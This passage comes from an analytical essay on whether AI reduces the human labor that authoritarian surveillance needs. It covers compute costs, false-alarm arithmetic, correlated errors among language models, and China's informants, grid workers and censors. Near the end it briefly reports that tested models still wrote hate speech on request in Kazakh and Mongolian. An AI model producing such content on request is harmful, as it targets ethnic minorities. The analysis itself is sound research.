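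Doing the same for China's 1.4 billion people would take about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly all the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that capacity from satellite pictures of the site's cooling equipment and from Huawei's chip sales, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. It also reports that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with about 76 percent of an H100's performance. Monitoring China's speech would take about 103,000 of these chips, or 11 percent of those sold.

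An hour of speech a day from everyone in China is about 17 trillion tokens, and Chinese users already process at least ten times that much with AI each day. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts the country's total use in June above 500 trillion tokens a day. IT Home's *China's AI inference data exceeds training data for the first time* (2026, in Chinese) reports a narrower count of 175 trillion by CCID, an institute under the industry ministry. Guancha's *Behind the 1,400-fold surge in tokens* (2026, in Chinese) explains that the larger figure covers more of the industry.

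Chips become a constraint when a government wants more than one quick reading by a mid-sized model. A model with ten times as many parameters would raise the requirement for China to about 255,000 H100-equivalents, or three times the capacity at Horinger. If that model also read nine earlier hours along with each new hour, the requirement would rise to about 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times the computing power of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March.

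Video needs even more computing power. With one camera for every ten people, China would have 140 million cameras. A mid-sized model examining one frame per second from each, day and night, would process about 3,000 trillion tokens a day, six times the country's total use in June. This would take 2,100 EFLOPS (quintillion operations per second), even if the chips always ran at peak speed. Official figures in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) put the capacity of all China's AI computers only slightly higher, and the country's computing facilities were already 71 percent in use. The two figures may be for operations at different precisions, so the comparison is rough. Skipping frames in which nothing moves would greatly reduce the computing needed, as would using small programs to recognize faces and license plates, which police already do.

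This limit will probably loosen. China's AI computing capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua's Korean-language report, and TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that the country aims to more than quadruple its present level. Reaching that goal depends partly on domestic chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and Epoch AI finds that a shortage of fast memory will restrict Huawei's output until about 2028.

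A government can also expand surveillance faster with chips than the Stasi could with officers. The Stasi spent years finding loyal recruits and could not simply reassign factory workers. A government that controls its data centers can move chips from customer service to surveillance within days. China would still have to give up some commercial AI to watch its people closely, but it can decide each year how much.

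### The costs that remain

The costs of interpreting speech, storing text and locating phones have fallen most. Software and equipment now do nearly all of this work. At the average Chinese token price, listening to one more person for an hour a day costs about $23 a year. Interpreting video is still expensive, but its cost should fall as chips improve.

Work that requires a person to be physically present has hardly become cheaper. Somebody has to clean the camera, visit the house, check the alert, persuade a frightened neighbor to inform, and make the arrest. These costs depend on wages, which usually rise as a country gets richer. According to Pei in China Leadership Monitor, Chinese authorities still assign teams of five people to watch a single important target around sensitive dates, such as the yearly session of the national legislature. Bankston and Soltani assumed the same number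 for the FBI. At their rates, following somebody on foot for a day costs $6,000, enough to have software listen to about 250 people for a year.

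## False alarms and the work that follows an alert

Software that reads everyone's messages produces alerts, and a government has to decide what to do about each one. When real opponents are rare, most alerts flag harmless people, and checking those alerts can take more staff than reading the messages once did.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose that 1,600 of the 16 million people in the imaginary East Germany are organizing against the government. The base rate, meaning the share of real threats in the population, is then one in 10,000. Software that rates every inhabitant flags 95 percent of the organizers and 1 percent of everyone else. Each harmless person it flags is a false positive.

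The result is 1,520 correct alerts and about 160,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is right, although the software judged 99 percent of people correctly. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of threats that the software detects and *f* the share of harmless people it flags, then

Share of alerts that are right = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Catching more organizers would hardly help, because even catching all 1,600 would leave the 160,000 false alarms in place. For half the alerts to be right, the software could flag only about one harmless person in 10,500. That standard is hard to meet when the system runs every day. If each person had one conversation a day and the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000, it would still flag about 58,000 harmless people in a year.

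Putting a five-person surveillance team on every alert would take about 800,000 people, roughly nine times the staff of the Stasi. A shortage of labor would then limit how many alerts the state could follow up, rather than how much information it could interpret.

But no police force would begin with a team of five. If an officer could settle an alert in one day by checking records and making a visit, about 650 officers could work through all 160,000 in a year. Even if a new batch of that size arrived every month, the job would take fewer than 8,000 officers. False alarms therefore overwhelm a police force only when a quick check cannot clear people. A quick check works well for an unusual electricity bill but badly for a garden party, because an organizer will give the officer the same answers as an innocent host and will then know that the police are interested.

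The base rate also depends on whom the regime counts as a threat. If it wants to find everyone who dislikes the government, and that is a tenth of the population, about 91 percent of the people the same software flags are correctly identified, but the state then has 1.7 million people to deal with. Pei told Cheung that China's blacklist covers about 1 percent of the population, and that a rise to 2 percent could overwhelm the system. In a country of 16 million, 1 percent is 160,000 people, so the false alarms from a single screening would fill a list of that size.

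### Adding a second automated review

A government could have a second program check everyone the first one flagged. If the second program has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag 1,444 of the organizers and only about 1,600 of the harmless people. That leaves about 3,000 alerts, nearly half of them correct. Assigning a five-person team to each would take about 15,000 people, a sixth of the Stasi's staff.

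This depends heavily on the assumption that the two programs' errors are independent. Both programs may take sarcasm literally, or treat a religious phrase as a sign of extremism. The second then repeats many of the first one's false alarms.

| False alarms that the second program repeats | Alerts left | Share that are right | Staff for five-person teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 3,000 | 47% | 15,000 |
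| 10% | 17,400 | 8% | 87,000 |
| 50% | 81,400 | 2% | 407,000 |

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them.

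Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per pair. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent.

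None of these tests involved political surveillance, where two models might share more or fewer mistakes than they did in the tests. A government could make the two programs' errors more independent by giving the second program different evidence, such as phone locations instead of transcripts. It could also use human reviewers, but relying on them caused the labor shortage in the first place.

A second review also cannot find the 80 organizers whom the first program missed. The government could run both programs on everyone and act when either one raised an alert. It would then have about 318,000 false alarms and would still miss any organizer whose way of speaking triggered neither program.

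### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian apply the arithmetic of rare events to a political choice they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A risk score, like a voice or face match, needs a threshold. A low threshold makes the state punish more harmless people, which causes a backlash, while a high one leaves more opponents free to organize. With invented error rates, the options in the country of 16 million might look like this:

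| Threshold | Organizers caught | Organizers missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1,584 | 16 | 800,000 |
| Low | 1,520 | 80 | 160,000 |
| High | 1,120 | 480 | 16,000 |
| Very high | 640 | 960 | 1,600 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two kinds of error, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". In this pattern, officials tighten controls around politically sensitive moments, provoke anger, then abruptly loosen the controls and try to repair the damage with propaganda.

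They argue that better AI will not end the dilemma because dissent will remain rare, people will learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and officials will distort the data. Local officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability, or exaggerate threats to look loyal when leaders demand vigilance.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that every threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed organizers, but better software can reduce one without increasing the other. If new software cut false positives from 1 percent to 0.01 percent without missing more organizers, the government would have 1,600 false alarms instead of 160,000 and could investigate them all. A dictatorship can also do a great deal of damage without the perfect police state they call "mathematically out of reach".

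### The algorithm registry

Anastasopoulos and Lian draw part of their evidence from a registry that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has run since March 2022. Platforms whose recommendation algorithms could affect public opinion or mobilize people must file details and a self-assessment, and update them when the system changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this reflects a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate.

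The registry is weak evidence for that, because it covers the algorithms that choose what users see on commercial platforms, not the systems the police use to choose suspects. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the first 30 public filings contained almost no meaningful detail. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed. Companies also upload security self-assessments, but the public cannot see them, so outsiders don't know whether they mention thresholds.

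China's rules for chatbots come closer to a written limit on errors. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets safety requirements for generative AI services. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a service must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions. Officials have therefore set a tolerance for mistakes in censorship, but it applies to chatbots' answers, not to police decisions about whom to suspect.

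### The blank-paper protests and the end of zero-COVID

Their main example is the end of China's "zero-COVID" policy, under which the government tried to stamp out every outbreak. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could keep its holder at home. People's codes sometimes turned red without explanation, and they had no workable way to appeal.

On November 24, 2022, a fire killed at least ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) reports that the building had been under lockdown for more than a hundred days, and that officials blamed the victims' weak "self-rescue skills". Students held vigils the next day. At a university in Nanjing, where the authorities had allegedly removed memorial posters, a woman stood holding a blank sheet of A4 paper. A man snatched it from her, but she kept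 her arms raised as if she were still holding it.

A video of the scene spread, and crowds copied the gesture. That weekend people held protests and vigils in at least 39 cities, and some in Shanghai called for China's leader, Xi Jinping, to step down. On December 7 the government dropped most of its COVID restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret the reversal as a classic case of whiplash, in which rigid controls caused so much anger that the government had to loosen them.

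Other accounts give the protests a smaller role. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, attributes the decision mainly to cost and to the Omicron variant, which was spreading despite the lockdowns. Xi had signaled a gradual relaxation on November 10, more than two weeks before the protests. Pei concludes that the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Thornton also thinks they were not the primary cause. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Communist Party newspaper, gives them more weight. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, he calls them a major political factor in speeding up the change. *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* attributes the rush to local governments that read Beijing's signals as permission and reopened ahead of the central government.

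The protests probably hastened the reversal, which supports the claim that controls on harmless people can provoke a backlash. But they are poor evidence about thresholds for detecting dissent, because the health code screened for infection risk, and a lockdown confined everyone in a building or district regardless of the color of their code. The government also loosened only its health policy and kept looking for the protesters.

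Police were much better at finding the protesters than at predicting the protests. Pei told Cheung that the system monitors known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones, and that the protests caught Beijing by surprise. Thornton reports that police used location data from phone networks to find participants and summoned them days after the protests. They also used face recognition, informants and the contacts of people already under arrest, and reconstructed networks of friends on the messaging app WeChat.

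If half the phones near a protest belong to protesters, the base rate is one in two instead of one in 10,000. A test that detects 95 percent of protesters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else is then right in 99 percent of its alerts. Surveillance therefore works far better for punishing protesters afterwards than for identifying organizers in advance.

### Regimes that accept false positives

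A regime that does not care whom it hurts can avoid much of the calibration dilemma by punishing people without finding out whether they are dangerous. The clearest case is Xinjiang, where officials interned almost two thirds of the people the police platform flagged in one week of June 2017.

The leaked police bulletin on that week, the Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), also describes difficulties in following up. Officials put 2,096 people under preventive surveillance and could not detain another 5,508 for the time being. Some had moved away, some had phones or identity documents in someone else's name, and some had died and other people were using their papers. The bulletin also describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle".

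The Party Committee called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and, rather than raising the threshold, ordered local forces to visit homes, question people and investigate thoroughly. Counting uncertainty against the suspect saves the labor of establishing innocence, but people still have to visit the homes and guard the camps.

Fear can also save labor, because people who think software monitors everything will censor themselves even if no one follows up an alert. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a "panopticon bluff", after the prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could observe any inmate at any moment. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, but it can last a long time. East Germans for decades overestimated how much the Stasi heard, and a regime can maintain the belief by acting on a small share of its alerts.

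The usual reply is that punishing innocent people at random removes the incentive to obey. A person deciding whether to resist compares the probability *r* of being punished for resisting with the probability *q* of being punished despite obeying. The threat of punishment deters resistance only to the extent that *r* exceeds *q*, so it gives people no reason to obey if obeying is just as dangerous.

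However, the reply is weak at the rates in the example. If the regime punishes everyone it flags, resisters face a 95 percent risk of punishment and obedient people a 1 percent risk, a difference of 94 percentage points. The incentive to obey weakens much only if the regime punishes a large part of the population or its opponents learn to hide. If careful organizers faced a risk of only 3 percent, the difference would shrink to two percentage points.

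Punishment in Xinjiang was partly predictable. People could lower their risk by deleting WhatsApp or staying away from a mosque, and such rules can produce a great deal of obedience. But people whom the platform flagged for having relatives abroad could not protect themselves by obeying, and they had reason to hate the regime more than before.

Fear also makes the regime's information worse. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification, in which people pretend to be loyal while hiding their grievances. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who know they are being watched may also lose trust in the institutions that watch them, and so become more likely to protest.

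### Penalties that need no officer

Arrests take officers, but a computer can impose light penalties automatically, such as refusing to sell someone a train ticket. These penalties combine follow-up and enforcement in one step, at almost no cost per person. A regime that cannot investigate 160,000 people can still send each of them a warning, slow their accounts or keep them out of the capital for a week.

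The best-known political case comes from Henan province in 2022, when customers of several rural banks could not withdraw their savings. Officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to keep them from traveling to protest. This allowed a few officials to stop people across the country without sending anyone to their homes.

China's campaign against telecom fraud suggests how far automated blocking can go. China Daily's *China ringing up wins against telecom fraud* reports that the authorities intercepted 2.75 billion fraudulent phone calls and 2.28 billion suspicious text messages, and shut down about 6 million domain names and websites. Police detained about 78,000 suspects. A government could use the same blocking equipment to stop calls between activists.

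Some restrictions do not require the state to identify anyone. In October 2022 a lone protester hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing, and people shared his slogans on the subway through AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby iPhones. Thornton describes a later software update that limited receiving files from strangers to ten minutes at a time. The update made it harder for everyone to spread material this way and created no alerts for anyone to check.

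Light penalties weaken the calibration dilemma, since a person barred from buying a ticket is usually less angry than one sent to a camp. Appeals can also take little labor. If one in ten of the 160,000 appealed and each appeal took an hour, eight clerks could handle them in a year.

Blocking people's travel also has drawbacks. Unlike secret surveillance, it reveals the state's interest to the target, and a group that compares its members' experiences may work out what triggered the block. In Henan the depositors understood what had happened, and the episode damaged the health code's reputation as a neutral medical tool. They protested anyway in July, and the protest ended in violence. Officials had identified the right people but still could not make them give up their savings.

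### How people adapt

People who know that software is monitoring them change what they say and do. Participants in the blank-paper protests had picked up advice from Hong Kong's 2019 protests, such as switching off devices before leaving home, paying in cash and wearing masks. Carrozza and colleagues add that Chinese protesters also organize by word of mouth and through in-person groups.

Protesters sometimes hide their meaning. When police in Beijing told a crowd not to call for an end to lockdowns, it began chanting for more lockdowns and more tests. Internet users filled posts with the word "good". Students at Tsinghua University held up an equation by the physicist Alexander Friedmann, perhaps because his name in Chinese sounds like "free man". A model could classify these messages as support for the government or as nonsense.

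Adaptation can also spoil the data that software learns from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more a regime represses people, the less they reveal, and the less a model can learn from the regime's data. An earlier abstract of the work, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data. AI censored less accurately where censorship and repression had been greater, and its performance fell further in crises, when people said what they thought. More data did not easily fix the problem.

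Newer language models may have this problem less, because they are trained on text from all over the world and can interpret an unfamiliar joke from its context. Censors can also move fast, and after they deleted a post with ten questions for China's health authorities, they blocked the phrase "the eleventh question". But a new code may need to work for only a few days. The use of blank paper as a protest symbol spread from one campus to dozens of cities in a weekend, and Pei thinks a government that does not crack down within 24 hours will face imitators.

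Codes and silence also hurt the opposition. Strangers understood a blank sheet of paper because almost everyone in China already knew what the protesters wanted to say. A movement with a less familiar grievance has to explain it, and the plainer the explanation, the more easily software can find it. An organizer who leaves their phone at home and speaks only to trusted friends may escape detection but will recruit few people.

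These precautions do not help much against informants either. Pei told Cheung that a mask or hat can defeat a camera and aluminum foil can block a phone's signal, but that people do not know which of their colleagues report to the government.

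## China: machines alongside millions of informants

*The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), cites outside estimates that China has hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras. Cameras and software do not appear to have replaced informants, however. Minxin Pei estimates that China has between 9.8 and 15.4 million informants, or 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population.

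### How Pei counted

Pei first planned to write about repression in general because he expected a weak economy to make the Communist Party rely on it more. He chose to focus on surveillance after reading press reports about China's high-tech system and finding little thorough research behind them.

Official figures on informants and their targets are hard to find, so Pei pieced together his national estimates from scattered local figures. China has nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions, and most publish a yearbook with short reports on the year's accomplishments, including those of the police. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that some sensitive information "is bound to leak" this way.

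The method has two weaknesses. Local officials write yearbooks to report achievements, so they may count informants who never supply anything, as Stasi officers did. The yearbooks also contain much more information about people than about software. Pei acknowledges that the technical details of the system are highly classified and that outsiders know little about how it works. His conclusion that labor and organization are its backbone may partly reflect which half of the system he could study.

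Pei's figures can be set beside those for East Germany:

| | East Germany, late 1980s | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16 million | 1.4 billion |
| Secret police | 91,000 (one per 180 people) | About 100,000 (one per 14,000) |
| Informants | 109,000 to 189,000 (0.7 to 1.2%) | 9.8 to 15.4 million (0.7 to 1.1%) |

China thus has about as many informants per person as East Germany had, even though it has technology the Stasi lacked. The comparison is loose because the Stasi registered each informant with an officer, while Pei counts *xinxiyuan* ("information personnel"), the most general kind of Chinese informant, and leaves out informants the police recruit themselves.

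The secret police force is much smaller. Pei's figure in The Diplomat covers only the domestic security bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, and China has a separate Ministry of State Security. But even if the total were ten times his figure, there would be only one officer for every 1,400 people.

China manages with so few secret police because it spreads the work across many organizations, which Pei calls distributed surveillance. At every level of government, party committees for political and legal affairs assign tasks to the police, universities, state-owned companies and neighborhood committees. Many of these bodies pay their own security staff. The Economist's *China’s methods of surveillance* describes students who monitor others in their dormitories and party cells that monitor employees in private firms. In Parete (2024), *China’s Sentinel State*, Pei explains that this arrangement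 has a political advantage, because a single large agency like the Stasi could threaten the party. None of this depends on computers, so organization probably explains more of the difference in secret police numbers than technology does.

### What informants and grid workers do

Pei estimates that two watch lists together cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people. The Ministry of Public Security runs one, called Key Populations. The other, Key Individuals, probably belongs to the political-legal committees. It includes people who repeatedly petition the government over a grievance, members of banned religious groups, former soldiers and ethnic minorities.

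There is roughly one *xinxiyuan* for each person on the lists, but most of what these informants report is not about those people. Pei told Cheung that only about 3 percent of it is "enemy intelligence", such as what a dissident or a member of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong is planning. The other 97 percent concerns society in general and helps officials notice trouble early.

The police's own informants are more specialized. Pei found a rare breakdown of their work in a police gazette from Shaanxi province. About 10 percent infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 percent watched places such as libraries, railway stations and shopping malls, and the remaining half simply told their handlers what they heard.

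Most *xinxiyuan* are unpaid. The party can recruit them because it controls so many jobs and opportunities and can punish people who refuse. Watching someone closely takes far more labor than reporting on them occasionally. Local authorities assign five-person teams to watch some people around sensitive dates. Giving everyone on the two lists a team like this would take between 36 and 64 million people, so officials have to reserve these teams for a few.

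Through grid management, the party tries to make neighborhood watching systematic. The system began in Beijing about two decades ago and spread nationwide from the mid-2010s. Officials divide a town into grids of about 1,000 people, or 300 households, and assign each one an attendant, who patrols it and reports problems through a phone app. Covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million attendants. In Radio Free Asia's *China recruits thousands to monitor its citizens' words and deeds*, a party committee in Sichuan lists what it wants attendants to find, including "reactionary propaganda" and illegal preaching. Attendants also report damaged public facilities.

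Early in the pandemic, Pei wrote in China Leadership Monitor that only wealthy cities had so far made real progress with the grid system and that most grids were probably neighborhood committees with a new name. Grid attendants then became essential to the lockdowns. Phone tracking also helped, but cameras were of little use while people were shut in their homes.

By Pei's figures, an average grid contains five to nine people on the watch lists. He thinks adding a further 1 percent of the population, or ten more people per grid, could overwhelm the system. This estimate is a judgment, because Pei does not calculate how much each part of the system could handle.

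### Language models in policing

Like the Stasi, Chinese police collected more information than they could process. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a 2018 handbook on police data systems that repeatedly discusses this problem. Its screenshots from Hunan province show that a single officer could already look up hotel stays in real time, train and plane journeys, phone contacts and bank records. The officer needed a login but no court order. One weakness was that many officers had not been trained to enter data properly.

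Chinese authorities began adding language models to this system in early 2025. That February, the city of Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. Many police bureaus made similar announcements. A bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said its new platform could analyze suspects' movements and the features of vehicles to help decide where to send officers.

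Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and judge that city systems are still at an early stage in using generative AI. Procurement records are also limited as evidence because they show only what an agency wanted to buy. In a 2023 document, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, asked for software that would watch for crowds and raise an alarm. The software was supposed to "completely overturn the previous model of manual monitoring", but most of the violations listed in the document were matters such as illegal parking and unlicensed street vending. Pei told Parete that security agencies may buy more cameras than they need, and that officials may spend the money on better offices and salaries instead.

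Even when software identifies a suspect quickly, police officers still have to make the arrest. A police newspaper described a 2020 case in which Hangzhou's system matched a man in public to a wanted fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Robots have so far taken over only minor duties. Xinhua (2026) reports that Hangzhou put 15 robots at downtown intersections in May to direct pedestrians and cyclists, give directions and assist human officers.

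Some designs would make human reports more useful to the state. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes patents for systems that feed grid workers' reports into AI. Huawei's system would work out exactly where a worker took a photograph. A law university in Chongqing designed a system to rate how dangerous petitioners are. It would use cameras and sound sensors in the rooms where they meet officials, along with "life observations", such as whether a person has lacked steady work for over a year or has stayed indoors for seven days. A neighbor or grid worker is the obvious source for the last observation. It is unclear how many of these systems anyone has built.

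At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, vendors also advertised cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation" (Zhang 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). A camera may be able to estimate a pulse, but, as with emotion recognition, there is little reason to believe it can detect a motive.

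### Courts and censorship

AI appears to save the most labor on work that involves reading documents. In April 2025, Anhui province introduced a system that helps prosecutors handle theft, assault and driving cases. It reportedly cut the time they need to review a case by 50 to 70 percent. If that is accurate, the same staff could review two to three times as many cases.

In 2023, Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and they added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model's recommendation, by dropping a case when it recommends prosecution or choosing probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and send a form to a superior for approval.

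Censorship is more automated. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the work, scanning huge numbers of posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. Tencent, which owns WeChat, sells a tool that can also check group chats and announcements inside workplaces. Baidu's version sorts material by risk, and human reviewers then handle the difficult cases, such as satire and coded speech.

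Companies were still hiring these reviewers in 2025. In 100 job advertisements ASPI examined, employers wanted "political acumen" and a feel for what might become sensitive. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840), which is below the average in large cities. Reviewers also correct the software's mistakes and report new slang to its engineers, so they help train a system that Ryan and colleagues expect will later need fewer of them. The advertisements cannot show whether the total number of censors is rising or falling.

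AI is particularly weak in minority languages. Commercial developers have little reason to build good models for China's 12 million Uyghurs or 6 million Tibetans, and employers still advertise for censors who read their languages. A law in force since the summer of 2026 requires platforms to delete and report material that undermines "ethnic unity". Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that AI cannot yet fully meet these demands. The models they tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian.

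That test is more direct evidence of poor safeguards than of poor language ability, since writing hate speech in a language requires a fairly good command of it. A government-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is also developing models that the market does not supply, for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring public opinion.

### Whether staffing has fallen

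Most of the evidence suggests that China has added surveillance software without reducing its workforce. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, describes a party-state apparatus "bigger, better organized and resourced than ever before", which combines Mao-era mobilization of ordinary people with digital surveillance. South China Morning Post's *It helped China enforce zero-Covid* reports on a 2024 plan to make community work a proper profession, which could absorb grid workers hired during the pandemic. In 2023, the Ministry of Public Security pledged to send more officers to police stations and residential communities.

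Radio Free Asia's *China ramps up surveillance of residents through video cameras* (2025) describes a Chongqing district that combines cameras with grid leaders, full-time and part-time grid members, and more than 10,000 party volunteers. "The key to governance lies in people," said Lin, who was presenting the system. The Chinese police campaign against critics that OpenAI uncovered used AI models but still had at least several hundred staff.

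Grid workers complain that there are too few of them. In May 2026 a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province described them as having little authority and too many duties. Community staff asked for "AI grid workers" to answer routine questions about government policy and paperwork. If the authorities agree, human grid workers may have more time for patrols and visits.

This evidence doesn't rule out that AI saves labor. There appears to be no public year-by-year count of grid workers, informants or censors, and the government might have hired even more people without the software. The party also has reasons other than efficiency to keep its volunteers, since taking part ties them to it.

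Rinaldi and Mei (2026) offer another explanation in a RAND report, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*. Xi Jinping has centralized political authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy that does the work is still fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei regard AI as "a workaround, not a restructuring", which the party is adding to the existing agencies, and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities. On this view, staff numbers would not fall quickly even if the software worked well, because nobody is reorganizing the agencies around it.

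### Which of Pei's reasons still hold

Pei published his book in early 2024, and most of his evidence predates language models that could read ordinary speech and writing well. He gave several reasons why technology could not replace people, and these models affect each reason differently.

One limit was that high-tech surveillance mainly captures what people do in public. Language models weaken this limit considerably. A camera cannot film a family dinner, but software can read the messages the family sends afterwards and interpret their calls. Surveillance now mainly misses conversations that no device records and those that encryption protects.

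Models could also supply much of the information that *xinxiyuan* provide. If 97 percent of it describes the general state of society, software could extract much of that from online posts, complaints to government offices and grid workers' logs. The remaining 3 percent is harder to replace, because dissidents know that the state reads their messages and share their plans only with people they trust. China could not necessarily dismiss 97 percent of its informants, because the party cannot know in advance which workshop or dormitory will produce a protest and so benefits from having somebody in each.

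Evasion is still a problem for the state. A better model cannot recover a face behind a mask or the signal of a phone in a shielded bag. It can detect that something is missing, such as a phone that goes silent the day before an anniversary, but a person then has to find out why.

Pei also argued that local officials and informants have to verify where people on the lists are. For anyone who carries a phone, its location provides most of this information. An office could replace some visits with automated video calls that check the person's face. But a call cannot stop a determined petitioner from taking a train to Beijing, and preventing such trips is one of the main reasons for watching petitioners.

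It is less certain that AI can help with coordination. Pei thinks people coordinate far better than technology does, through yearly meetings that pass the party's security agenda down to each level. A model that summarizes reports from hundreds of offices could shorten some of this work, but it cannot make a county police chief share data with a rival agency. If local officials conceal bad news, the summary will leave it out too.

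These changes weaken part of Pei's warning about overload. Software could read the messages of another 14 million people for little money and rank them by apparent risk, so the state could probably still interpret messages and set priorities if the watch lists doubled. But it would need more visits, warnings and five-person teams as officials decided to confront more people. Pei made this point to Parete about the last few percent of online activity that the party does not control. The government would have to hire people to monitor it and then harass whoever they caught, and he asked, "what if they keep posting?" Language models reduce the cost of the monitoring, but most of the cost of the harassment remains.

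### Selling the system abroad

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. Pei told The Diplomat that foreign buyers get a substantial improvement. Chinese equipment is cheap because companies make it in huge quantities, the Chinese police have already tested it, and manufacturers can maintain it cheaply. But buyers "cannot import the CCP", he told China Leadership Monitor. Without a party that reaches into workplaces and villages and controls people's careers, they are unlikely to recruit a vast network of mostly unpaid informants.

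Pei was thinking mainly of cameras and phone tracking, which show a government where people are. Language models can also interpret what people say, which is part of what informants do. A regime may not need to buy these models from China, because it can download a capable one for free. China Media Project found that a Shenzhen company had proposed using Meta's Llama model to look for "negative sentiment" on social media.

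Two cases suggest that software can partly make up for weak organization. Moscow has no equivalent of China's grid attendants, yet its police used the metro's face recognition system to detain known protesters before public holidays. Israel's Unit 8200 had no party cells in the West Bank, yet its sources said language software increased arrests there. But both states had large and disciplined forces to make the arrests. A government whose police are few, corrupt or unreliable would do less with the same alerts.

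Regimes without a Leninist party can also obtain informants. In Small Wars Journal's *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (2026), Arash Beidollahkhani describes how Iran gathers reports through security bodies, universities and offices that monitor workplaces, and how Russians denounce one another online in wartime. Some people inform out of belief, others out of jealousy, ambition or fear of losing a job. He argues that AI amplifies such networks but does not replace them. Software could be particularly useful for sifting volunteers' denunciations, which the Stasi distrusted because many were unreliable. A model could compare thousands of them with phone and travel records and discard the least plausible, but it could not place an informant in a group where nobody had volunteered.

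Some writers expect the market to have much larger effects. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, sees the main danger of AI under authoritarian rule as the ability to suppress any protest. Iran is a counterexample so far, since its cameras did not keep crowds off the streets in January 2026. Weber, in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, is concerned with what China's newer technologies could make possible elsewhere, and notes that China also collects data abroad. A sale or a new capability does not show that the buyer has gained lasting control. For example, a ministry that buys a command center may lack trained staff to run it.

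Language could also limit what buyers get, at least for a while. Kazakhstan's national language is Kazakh, in which Lopez and Ottinger found the models' safeguards inadequate. The Minzu University laboratory says it has built a large knowledge base for Kazakh, and it plans to use its monitoring platform for countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program, as well as for minorities at home. If the work succeeds, a government in Central Asia could obtain software that reads its citizens' posts in their own language, but it would still need its own people to visit those citizens.

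## Who can still refuse to cooperate

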